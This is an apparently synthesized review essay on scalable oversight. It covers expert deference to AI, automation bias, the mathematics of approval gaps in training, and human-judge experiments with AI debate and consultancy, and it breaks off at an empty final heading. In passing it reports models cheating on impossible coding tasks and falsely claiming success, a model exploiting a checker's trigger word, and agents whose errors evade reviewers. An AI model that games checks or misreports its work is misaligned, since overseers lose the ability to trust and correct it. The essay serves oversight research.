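# Do Experts Defer to Impressive AI? A Failure Mode of Scalable Oversight

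## What scalable oversight asks of human experts

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that develops methods for people to evaluate AI outputs correctly even when the AI is more capable than they are at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as how to train an AI system well with only limited human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as how to supervise systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

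People judge an AI system's outputs both in training and in use. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually refine it through reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. Once the system is in use, a programmer merges its code, a doctor signs off on its reading of a scan, or a researcher accepts its analysis. The person making either kind of judgment is the overseer. A careless approval in use lets one bad output through, but a careless preference in training can do more damage because the model learns from it. If overseers regularly reward answers that only look right, the model gets better at making its answers look right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as an open problem what happens to such training once outputs exceed human understanding.

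When overseers know more than the AI system, they can check its work much as a teacher marks homework. Oversight is harder when the system knows more than they do. People most want AI help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgment to tell whether the help is any good. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call this a potential "dependency trap".

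Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues also note that Anthropic counted its model Claude as leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, where "leading" means that a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. The definition doesn't require the human to understand the result. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That goes a little far, since someone who cannot follow a program can still run tests on it, but such an approver is no longer judging the work itself.

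### Debate, consultancy and critique

Researchers have proposed several procedures to help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system, and three come up repeatedly in experiments on human overseers.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The judge assesses the arguments and does not have to solve the underlying task, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Debate works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive than false ones.

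Consultancy uses a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Experimenters usually assign the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50 percent. In open consultancy, the AI adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always agrees scores exactly as well as the adviser.

A critique is a written list of flaws in an output, meant to help the overseer judge it. *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions coding as one field where developers have trained models to write critiques. The overseer still has to decide which listed flaws are real and whether an important flaw is missing.

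All three procedures reduce the human's work but leave a part that the human must do independently. A debate judge who tries to guess which side the AI "really" favors, and votes for it, is simply accepting the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore describe the ideal judge as someone who has no prior view and does not know which side the model favors, and they doubt that real judges will often meet this description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of open problems, also lists reliable oversight despite systematic human errors as a research frontier. How well these protocols would work in daily use is unknown. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading lab using one in production.

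### Deferring, relying too much and being persuaded

An overseer defers when they adopt the AI's answer or preference because it is the AI's, without an independent check. Unlike deference, which is defined by the overseer's reason for accepting an answer, overreliance and under-reliance depend on whether accepting or rejecting it was correct, so these two terms apply only where a right answer exists.

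| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

Deferring to an AI and following its wrong advice are different things, and either can happen without the other. A radiologist who accepts a correct AI reading without looking at the scan has deferred, but a count of errors won't include the case. Conversely, a radiologist who studies the scan for ten minutes and still misses what the AI missed has followed wrong advice without deferring. Engineers who study how people work with machines have older terms for two kinds of failure, misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for relying on it too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that disuse often starts with false alarms.

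Many expert decisions have no right answer to score against. For example, two competent statisticians can choose different comparison groups and both defend their choices. An AI agent may still favor one of several defensible options, and researchers can measure whether people follow it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this in a trial with causal-inference analysts, but they leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along".

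Deferring to an AI can be hard to distinguish from being persuaded by it. A competent reviewer should change their mind when given a good argument, and an overseer whom no AI could ever persuade would be useless. The difference is whether the reviewer's agreement depends on the argument or on trust in the AI. Suppose an AI tells an economist that a data set is too small for a certain test. If the economist works through the sample-size calculation before agreeing, a mistake in it would change the verdict. An economist who agrees because the AI is usually right about such things would accept the claim despite the mistake. Most real reviewing falls somewhere in between, with reviewers checking a few steps and trusting the rest. Oversight can also fail without deference, when an overseer follows a bad argument attentively and is persuaded by it, and advising that overseer to "think for yourself"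 would not fix the problem.

### Automation bias, from cockpits to chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how human vigilance changed as computers took over monitoring flights. In *Automation*, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

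In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students used a simulated cockpit display. Half had an automated aid, and the experimenters told them that it could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. The display gave these students enough information to catch every error the aid made. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group, and followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives.

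Research on automation bias included experts almost from the start. After the work with students, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly scenarios that offered openings for both kinds of error. Pilots describing their decisions afterward were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, which was an early reason to distrust an expert's own account of having checked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reported that complacency, the slackening of attention when other tasks compete for it, occurs in both naive and expert participants and does not go away with simple practice. This shows that experts are not immune to complacency, but not that they are as prone to it as novices.

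The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, extends the concept of automation bias to general-purpose AI. It sees evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and judges that the evidence for generative AI has grown since January 2025. According to the report, people can follow wrong advice because they overlook cues that would reveal the error or because they believe the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. In one randomized experiment the report cites, 2,784 participants did an annotation task and were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

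Training should help experts who defer because they overlook cues, since much of it teaches them what errors look like. If they defer because they believe the system is superior, training helps only while that belief is false. An expert who has watched a model outperform colleagues for a year has good reason to think it the better judge, and that reason gets stronger as the model improves.

Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A rate measured in a cockpit therefore does not transfer to a code review. The remedies they list include giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly and deliberately, and running "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. They are cautious about all such remedies, partly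 because people delegate to AI to save effort.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, often works alongside automation bias and is easily confused with it. Automation bias concerns the source of a claim, while confirmation bias concerns what the overseer already believes. In oversight, that belief is often that the model is good. Recchia and colleagues remark that even highly trained judges may assume that a system is extremely competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. An overseer who starts with that assumption will read an ambiguous result as a success, which can lead to overreliance. Confirmation bias can also cause under-reliance, because experts have firm opinions about their own subject and may find reasons to dismiss a correct output they disagree with.

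### Expertise in the subject, in the method and in reviewing

"Expert" can refer to several skills, and a person may have one without the others. One is knowledge of the subject, such as a cardiologist's knowledge of hearts. Another is knowledge of method, such as a statistician's knowledge of when a comparison is valid. A third is practice at reviewing, such as that of an auditor or a senior programmer who regularly looks for faults in other people's work.

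*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an AI agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and with it off. The proper procedure is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. Because that fly happened to move at a typical speed, the final figures fell within tolerance, and the team at first counted the task as a success. The lead researcher later described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Knowing how fast flies move would not have exposed the shortcut, since the speeds were plausible. Someone had to check how the agent arrived at them and recognize that the method was invalid.

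The same laboratory ran into a different kind of error. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code runs and the graph looks fine, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement. A reviewer who has seen this bug before will check for it out of habit, even if they don't study flies.

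A finding about one kind of expertise may not hold for another. Subject experts usually catch an error because the conclusion conflicts with something they know. This check is weakest for new conclusions, which are what people hope to get from a very capable AI. Method experts can examine a conclusion that nobody has reached before, if they can see the steps and have time to follow them. Reviewers rely on a sense of where mistakes are likely to be. They learned it from human work, where sloppy arguments often come with sloppy writing, so it may mislead them about fluent text from a machine. The oversight procedure also affects which kind of expertise is needed. In debate, for example, a chemist judges an argument about chemistry, which is partly a reviewer's task.

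None of these skills includes knowledge of AI itself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, raises the possibility that the average officer lacks the technical background to understand how AI systems go wrong, even if well trained in other ways.

### What would count as protection

The questions about experts are how much, if at all, skill lowers the rate at which overseers accept wrong AI outputs, and whether that protection shrinks as the outputs become more impressive. Experiments in which lay users stop saying "I don't know" once they have an AI's answer do not settle these questions, because a layperson has little to check the answer against.

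Deference has to be measured by the share of wrong outputs that an overseer accepts. Overall accuracy is misleading, because an overseer who approves everything from a system that is right 95 percent of the time will also be right 95 percent of the time but will catch no errors. Something similar happened in Skitka's simulation, where students with the aid handled more events correctly overall than unaided students but missed the ones that the aid missed. A fair comparison of experts with novices also needs the share of right outputs they reject, because an expert who rejects everything would accept no wrong outputs.

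Experts who accept a wrong output may do so out of ignorance, not because the AI influenced them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites a stricter measure from an earlier review, which counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to wrong advice from the AI. This measure isolates the AI's influence, but it excludes every case in which the expert could not have reached the right answer alone, which are the cases researchers invented scalable oversight to handle.

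Whether protection shrinks is the hardest part to test, because an AI can become more impressive in more than one way. It can do so by building a better record. A review of automation research by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Passi and Singh similarly argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because their users grow complacent. An AI can also write more fluently without being right more often, and this may affect a trained reader differently than a good record does.

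Better systems also make different mistakes. As crude errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that an expert would have missed even without AI. Experts could then accept a higher proportion of wrong outputs, though there are fewer of them, while checking as carefully as ever. To distinguish this from growing deference, an experimenter would have to hold the errors fixed and vary only how impressive the system seems, or test how the same experts judge the same material without AI.

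## When deferring to a stronger system is reasonable, and what it costs oversight

Suppose an AI and a human expert each answer the same 1,000 two-choice questions. The AI is right 95 percent of the time and the expert 80 percent. Their errors are independent, so the expert does no worse than usual on the questions the AI gets wrong. The expert will disagree with the AI on 230 questions. The AI is right on 190 of these and wrong on 40, or 17 percent. On another ten questions, both give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement reveals the error.

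An expert who only wants the right answer should therefore take the AI's answer whenever the two disagree. This gives 950 correct answers, compared with 800 for an expert who ignores the AI. The case for deferring gets stronger as the AI improves. At 99 percent accuracy, the expert disagrees with the AI on 206 questions, and the AI is wrong on only 8 of them, or 4 percent. But an expert who always defers catches none of the AI's errors.

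The expert could instead treat each disagreement as a reason to look again. About one disagreement in six reveals a real error by the weaker AI, compared with about one in 26 for the stronger one. An expert who reopens 26 cases and finds that the AI was right in 25 has correctly learned that it is usually right when they disagree. The expert will probably reopen fewer cases next month, even without laziness or automation bias.

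The 80 percent is an average, and experts are better at some questions than others. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, experts should overrule the AI whenever they are more likely than the AI to be right on that question. On questions where the expert is 99 percent reliable, an AI that is right 95 percent of the time would be wrong in about 84 percent of their disagreements. To defer sensibly, experts therefore need to know which questions they are good at.

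Philosophers call the basic reasoning the track-record argument: if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict only lowers your accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the argument to AI and rejects its conclusion that the AI's verdict should replace the user's reasons entirely. A good record may lead users to assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. A doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict also has nothing left to check it against. Lange would have users defer by default but hold back in four cases:

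- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, although users have to keep forming their own views to notice when the last exception applies. But other people, or a training process, also use an overseer's verdict as evidence of whether the AI was right. A verdict copied from the AI can't provide that evidence, even if copying it was sensible.

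### What deference does to training

Approval can teach an AI to be right only if right outputs win approval more often than wrong ones. Let h be the overseer's accuracy when judging independently, and let d be the probability that the overseer defers and approves the output without judging it. The overseer approves a right output with probability d + (1 − d)h and a wrong one with probability d + (1 − d)(1 − h). Subtracting the second from the first gives the approval gap:

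(1 − d)(2h − 1)

For an expert with h = 0.8, the gap shrinks steadily as deference increases. The last column gives the share of verdicts that are correct when the AI is right 95 percent of the time.

| Chance of deferring (d) | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Approval gap | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 40% | 0.45 | 84% |
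| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 95% |

The overseer's verdicts become more accurate as they become less useful.

Statisticians call the approval gap Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modeled its effect on a common form of reinforcement learning, in which an automated checker passes or fails each answer in a group and training favors those that score above the group's average. In their model, wrong answers die out if the gap is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, the system learns nothing. As long as the gap stays positive, the checker's random errors affect how long learning takes but not the final result. They found the same boundary at zero in Python programming experiments where they deliberately added errors to the checker.

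Rad and colleagues studied automated checkers, but their result is fairly reassuring if it carries over to people. An expert who defers nine times in ten would still push training in the right direction. However, to establish that right outputs do better, a developer would need about 29 times as many verdicts from that expert as from one who never defers.

Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can also mean a worse result. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) compare runs by Rad and colleagues in which the gap was 0.3. The model ended at a score of 14.6 when the checker's errors were mostly wrong approvals, the kind deference produces, and 16.0 when they were mostly wrong rejections. With a perfect checker, it reached 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. When a checker rejected 5 percent of correct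 programs, raising its rate of wrong approvals from 5 to 50 percent lowered the peak reward only from 0.892 to 0.878, though with one run per setting. Training seems able to tolerate random leniency.

### Shared errors and outputs optimized for approval

An expert's errors are unlikely to be random. Suppose the expert is still right 80 percent of the time but shares 40 of the AI's 50 errors, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks. The expert catches only ten errors, and approves 83 percent of correct outputs and 80 percent of wrong ones. The approval gap falls from 0.60 to 0.03 without any deference. If the expert shares all 50 errors, the gap is −0.16, and in Rad and colleagues' model, training would make wrong answers more common.

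Training on the expert's verdicts can create this overlap. In the original example, the expert catches 40 of the AI's 50 errors. If training removes those 40, the remaining ten are the ones the expert approves. The AI is now right 99 percent of the time, but the expert catches none of its remaining errors. The assumption of independent errors therefore fails when the AI's record makes deferring look most reasonable. Experiments with human evaluators have found that training can also make wrong answers more convincing.

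Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they review, a model learned arithmetic from a checker that wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound checker, because it could get approval by writing that word. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

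A tired reviewer who misses errors at random is like the noisy checkers in the previous section, but one who defers whenever the work looks impressive is more like the checker that rewarded "python", because an AI can learn to make its work look impressive. In that case, d in the formula rises as training makes the outputs more polished, instead of staying fixed.

Training does not amplify every systematic weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong approvals that weak software tests produce naturally, and found no amplification. The tests still separated right from wrong on average, and although close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, those bugs did not become more common. Amplification seems to depend on whether the AI can find a weakness and trigger it reliably. Nobody has measured how often that is true of expert reviewers' weaknesses.

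### How a novice can choose between experts

Someone who cannot check an answer can still ask whether its source deserves trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He had human experts in mind, but a specialist facing a much stronger AI is in a position similar to the novice's. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of bias or self-interest, and their track records.

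Novices usually can't assess an argument's technical premises. They may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as modest evidence of expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since coaching can produce them. Smoothness is even weaker evidence with language models, because they write fluently about nearly everything.

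Goldman also shows that if a guru's disciple would repeat the guru's claim whether or not it was true, hearing it from the disciple gives no further reason to believe it. For a second opinion to add evidence, its source must be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, which is the same condition as an approval gap above zero. An expert who approves whatever the AI concludes does not meet this condition, so the expert's approval adds no evidence that the AI is right.

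The condition also limits what an overseer can learn by asking another AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. A second model is still worth consulting, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent expert's would be.

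Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. The same goes for an AI whose programs run or whose forecasts come true.

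### Trust carried from checkable to uncheckable tasks

A track record covers only the kinds of questions that eventually get an answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what the experiment implies, reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

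An expert who has watched an AI write excellent code for a year will probably expect its interpretations to be good as well. That is partly reasonable, since some abilities carry over, but the record comes from a biased sample. Developers can train an AI most effectively on tasks where they can check the answer, so its performance on those tasks is likely to overstate its performance elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. An expert would not have predicted those rates from the models' record on possible tasks.

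Even a fully checked result can contain an unchecked judgment. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether the statement expresses the problem people meant to solve. A mathematician who trusts the proof because Lean accepted it still has to read the statement to check that it matches the intended problem.

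The inference is weakest when it concerns an AI's aims. Recchia and colleagues suggest that judges who assume a model is competent may be inclined to believe that it is also aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. But a capable system with the wrong aims could answer checkable questions just as well as an aligned one. Goldman describes a human parallel in his discussion of self-interest. He cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. It is implausible that this difference arose because the companies' researchers knew less about cancer.

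### Undetected errors in automated alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which this kind of trust would matter a great deal. Developers would use AI agents for more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. The research would contribute to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the research agents have no hidden objectives themselves.

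Their argument starts from tasks that are fuzzy and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Agents that learn from flawed judgments will make errors that later human reviewers tend to miss. Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to find:

- Training favors work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones judges overlook.
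- Agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might, for example, give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
- Agents share training data and methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- They can produce more research than people can easily cross-check.
- Some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.

The argument about strange mistakes could also support the opposite conclusion, because a mistake no person would make may stand out to a reviewer. The concern about coinciding errors is harder to answer. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false, and would all clear the system if it were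 false. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5 percent, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would not bring it below 5 percent, so a reviewer could check each study competently and still be far too confident.

Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Physicists long believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, and gave it up after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can count on recovering this way, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

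They offer an argument but don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors. Some alignment work also needs much less expert judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy in other models, and benchmarks fixed in advance determined whether each method worked. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from did not improve their results. An expert can't approve a bad method if the decision depends on a benchmark, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

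### The judges that debate depends on

Debate is partly meant to avoid deference, since the judge hears both sides and has no single AI answer to adopt. In consultancy the judge hears only one AI adviser, and in one experiment stronger advisers made judges less accurate. But debate still depends on judges who find the true side more persuasive, and Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people could establish whether such judges exist.

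Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier of a judge's ability. A good judge can follow an argument they could never have invented and check whether it is consistent and agrees with known facts, so they can reach answers they could not reach alone. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is wrong, and the best strategy against that judge is to exploit the bias. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. They call this an intuition and warn that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

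Irving and Askell also distinguish skill at judging from knowledge of the subject. They note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, and ask whether skill at judging carries over to new fields, as it would have to if AIs produce unfamiliar arguments. In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, misunderstanding the question was enough to make a layperson believe the lying debater, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. There were too few judges to show that this format works, but the result is a reason to test it.

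### Reasons to worry less

Refusing to defer can also do harm. In the example at the start of this section, an expert who always trusts their own answer catches 40 errors but rejects 190 correct outputs, which in a hospital could be 190 correct diagnoses. Defenders of deference can fairly say that most people would rather have the AI's answer. But to justify deference in oversight, they would need to know the AI's accuracy on that kind of task, measured without relying on experts who had themselves deferred. If someone else regularly checks a random sample of outputs thoroughly, letting experts defer on the rest may do little harm.

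Experts may also get better at overseeing AI with practice. The blogger yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, compares the task to managing human specialists. He or she argues that managers who sit in on peer reviews and red-team exercises, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses, learn enough about the subject to ask better questions and miss fewer mistakes. yondonfu offers no data, but Irving and Askell cite research in which brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, though, while a reviewer who approves a subtly flawed analysis may never learn of the mistake. Lange worries that specialists who keep deferring will instead lose the skill to challenge the AI. Evidence for improvement would have to show reviewers catching a growing share of known errors, and doing so fast enough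 to keep up with the AI.

The most promising argument against deferring is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can be extremely slow, but checking a proposed pair takes one quick multiplication. If checking the AI's answers raises an expert's accuracy from 80 to 99 percent, most disagreements will come from the AI's errors, and the expert will no longer have a good reason to defer.

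It is unclear how many tasks are like this, and results from automated checkers give some reason for caution. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5 percent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. In another study they review, a checker without an answer key rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first but only 17 percent when a stronger model produced them. People may do better than that checker. Testing this would require giving the same experts wrong answers from weaker and stronger systems and comparing how many they catch.

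## Experiments with human judges of AI debates and one-sided advisers

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study scalable oversight before AI systems surpass human experts. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than specialists. Non-specialists try to get reliable answers from the model, and specialists then check how well they did. Cotra called this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

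Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, using questions with known answers in place of the specialists. They hired ten non-experts who could chat with a language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many specialized subjects. The other five answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY collection and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

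| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent with the model's help. Bowman and colleagues note that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. People overseeing a system that outperforms every expert would not have that feedback.

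### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Participants said they asked the model for facts before asking for an answer, and cleared the conversation to see whether the model would contradict what it had said. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested that part of the gain on the exam questions came simply from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

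A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57 percent, as the participants did alone. Replacing every guess with the model's answer raises the score to 76 percent if the model is right on 57 percent of those questions. The participants scored 75 percent with the model. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72 percent, five points below their actual score.

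The transcripts also suggest that cross-examining the model didn't produce the gains. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had helped, longer conversations should have led to right answers more often. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination was useless. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between message count and accuracy on the story questions, where participants could check the model's answer by searching the text for passages it quoted.

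Answering what they know and deferring to the model on the rest helps overseers only while they have knowledge the model lacks. Once the model has all their knowledge, this strategy scores no better than accepting every answer.

### Debates between better-informed advisers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY stories, but let only the advisers read them. Judges saw the advisers' arguments and short quotes that the software had verified. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a lone adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The advisers were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

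Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. They trained 30 judges and kept 21 who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well. Without an adviser, the judges answered 60 percent of the questions correctly, compared with at least 89 percent for people who have read the stories.

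Two later experiments replaced the stories with real topics on which judges might already hold opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

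| Experiment | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61% before, 60% after | 63% before, 70% after |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

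Debate did better than a single adviser everywhere except in the 2023 GPT-4 sessions, where the difference was too small to mean much. GPT-4 was a poor debater that used less than half as many quotes as people did and often repeated ones it had already given.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Carro and colleagues' debate judges started well below chance, so the 16-point gain makes debate look better than the final scores do. A judge who is right 58 percent of the time is also an unreliable overseer. Khan and colleagues warn that their success depended on verified quotes, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no source text to quote from, which may be one reason their judges did so much worse.

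Combining judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual votes after the debate, the groups were right 62.5 percent of the time, or 65 percent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the question first did not improve accuracy further.

### Why more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate

When an adviser is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy depends only on the approval gap:

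accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

A more persuasive adviser will usually win acceptance more often in both cases. Accuracy falls if wrong answers gain more than right ones.

Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affects a judge's accuracy by having one-sided advisers write several versions of each argument and keeping the version that another model rated most persuasive. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, not a person. The more versions there were to choose from, the less accurate the judge became. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the adviser models to be honest, so the models argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which left more room to improve the wrong arguments. In debates, the same selection made the judge more accurate because the honest side became more persuasive too.

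The evidence from human judges is less direct. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 80 percent of the time when GPT-4 was their only adviser and 74 percent when a person was. The people were usually much better liars. When defending wrong answers, they fooled the judges in 40 percent of sessions, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4. The human and AI sessions also differed in other ways, including when they took place and who took part. But current models argue far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the results with human advisers are probably the better guide to current models.

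Michael and colleagues also read the sessions in which judges went wrong. In 52 percent of the mistakes with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. These errors came more from missing evidence than from deference, and a debate opponent would have had every reason to present that evidence. In 46 percent of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

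Stronger AI may make oversight harder even with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but success in all four games declined as the AI became stronger.

### What a fixed error rate hides

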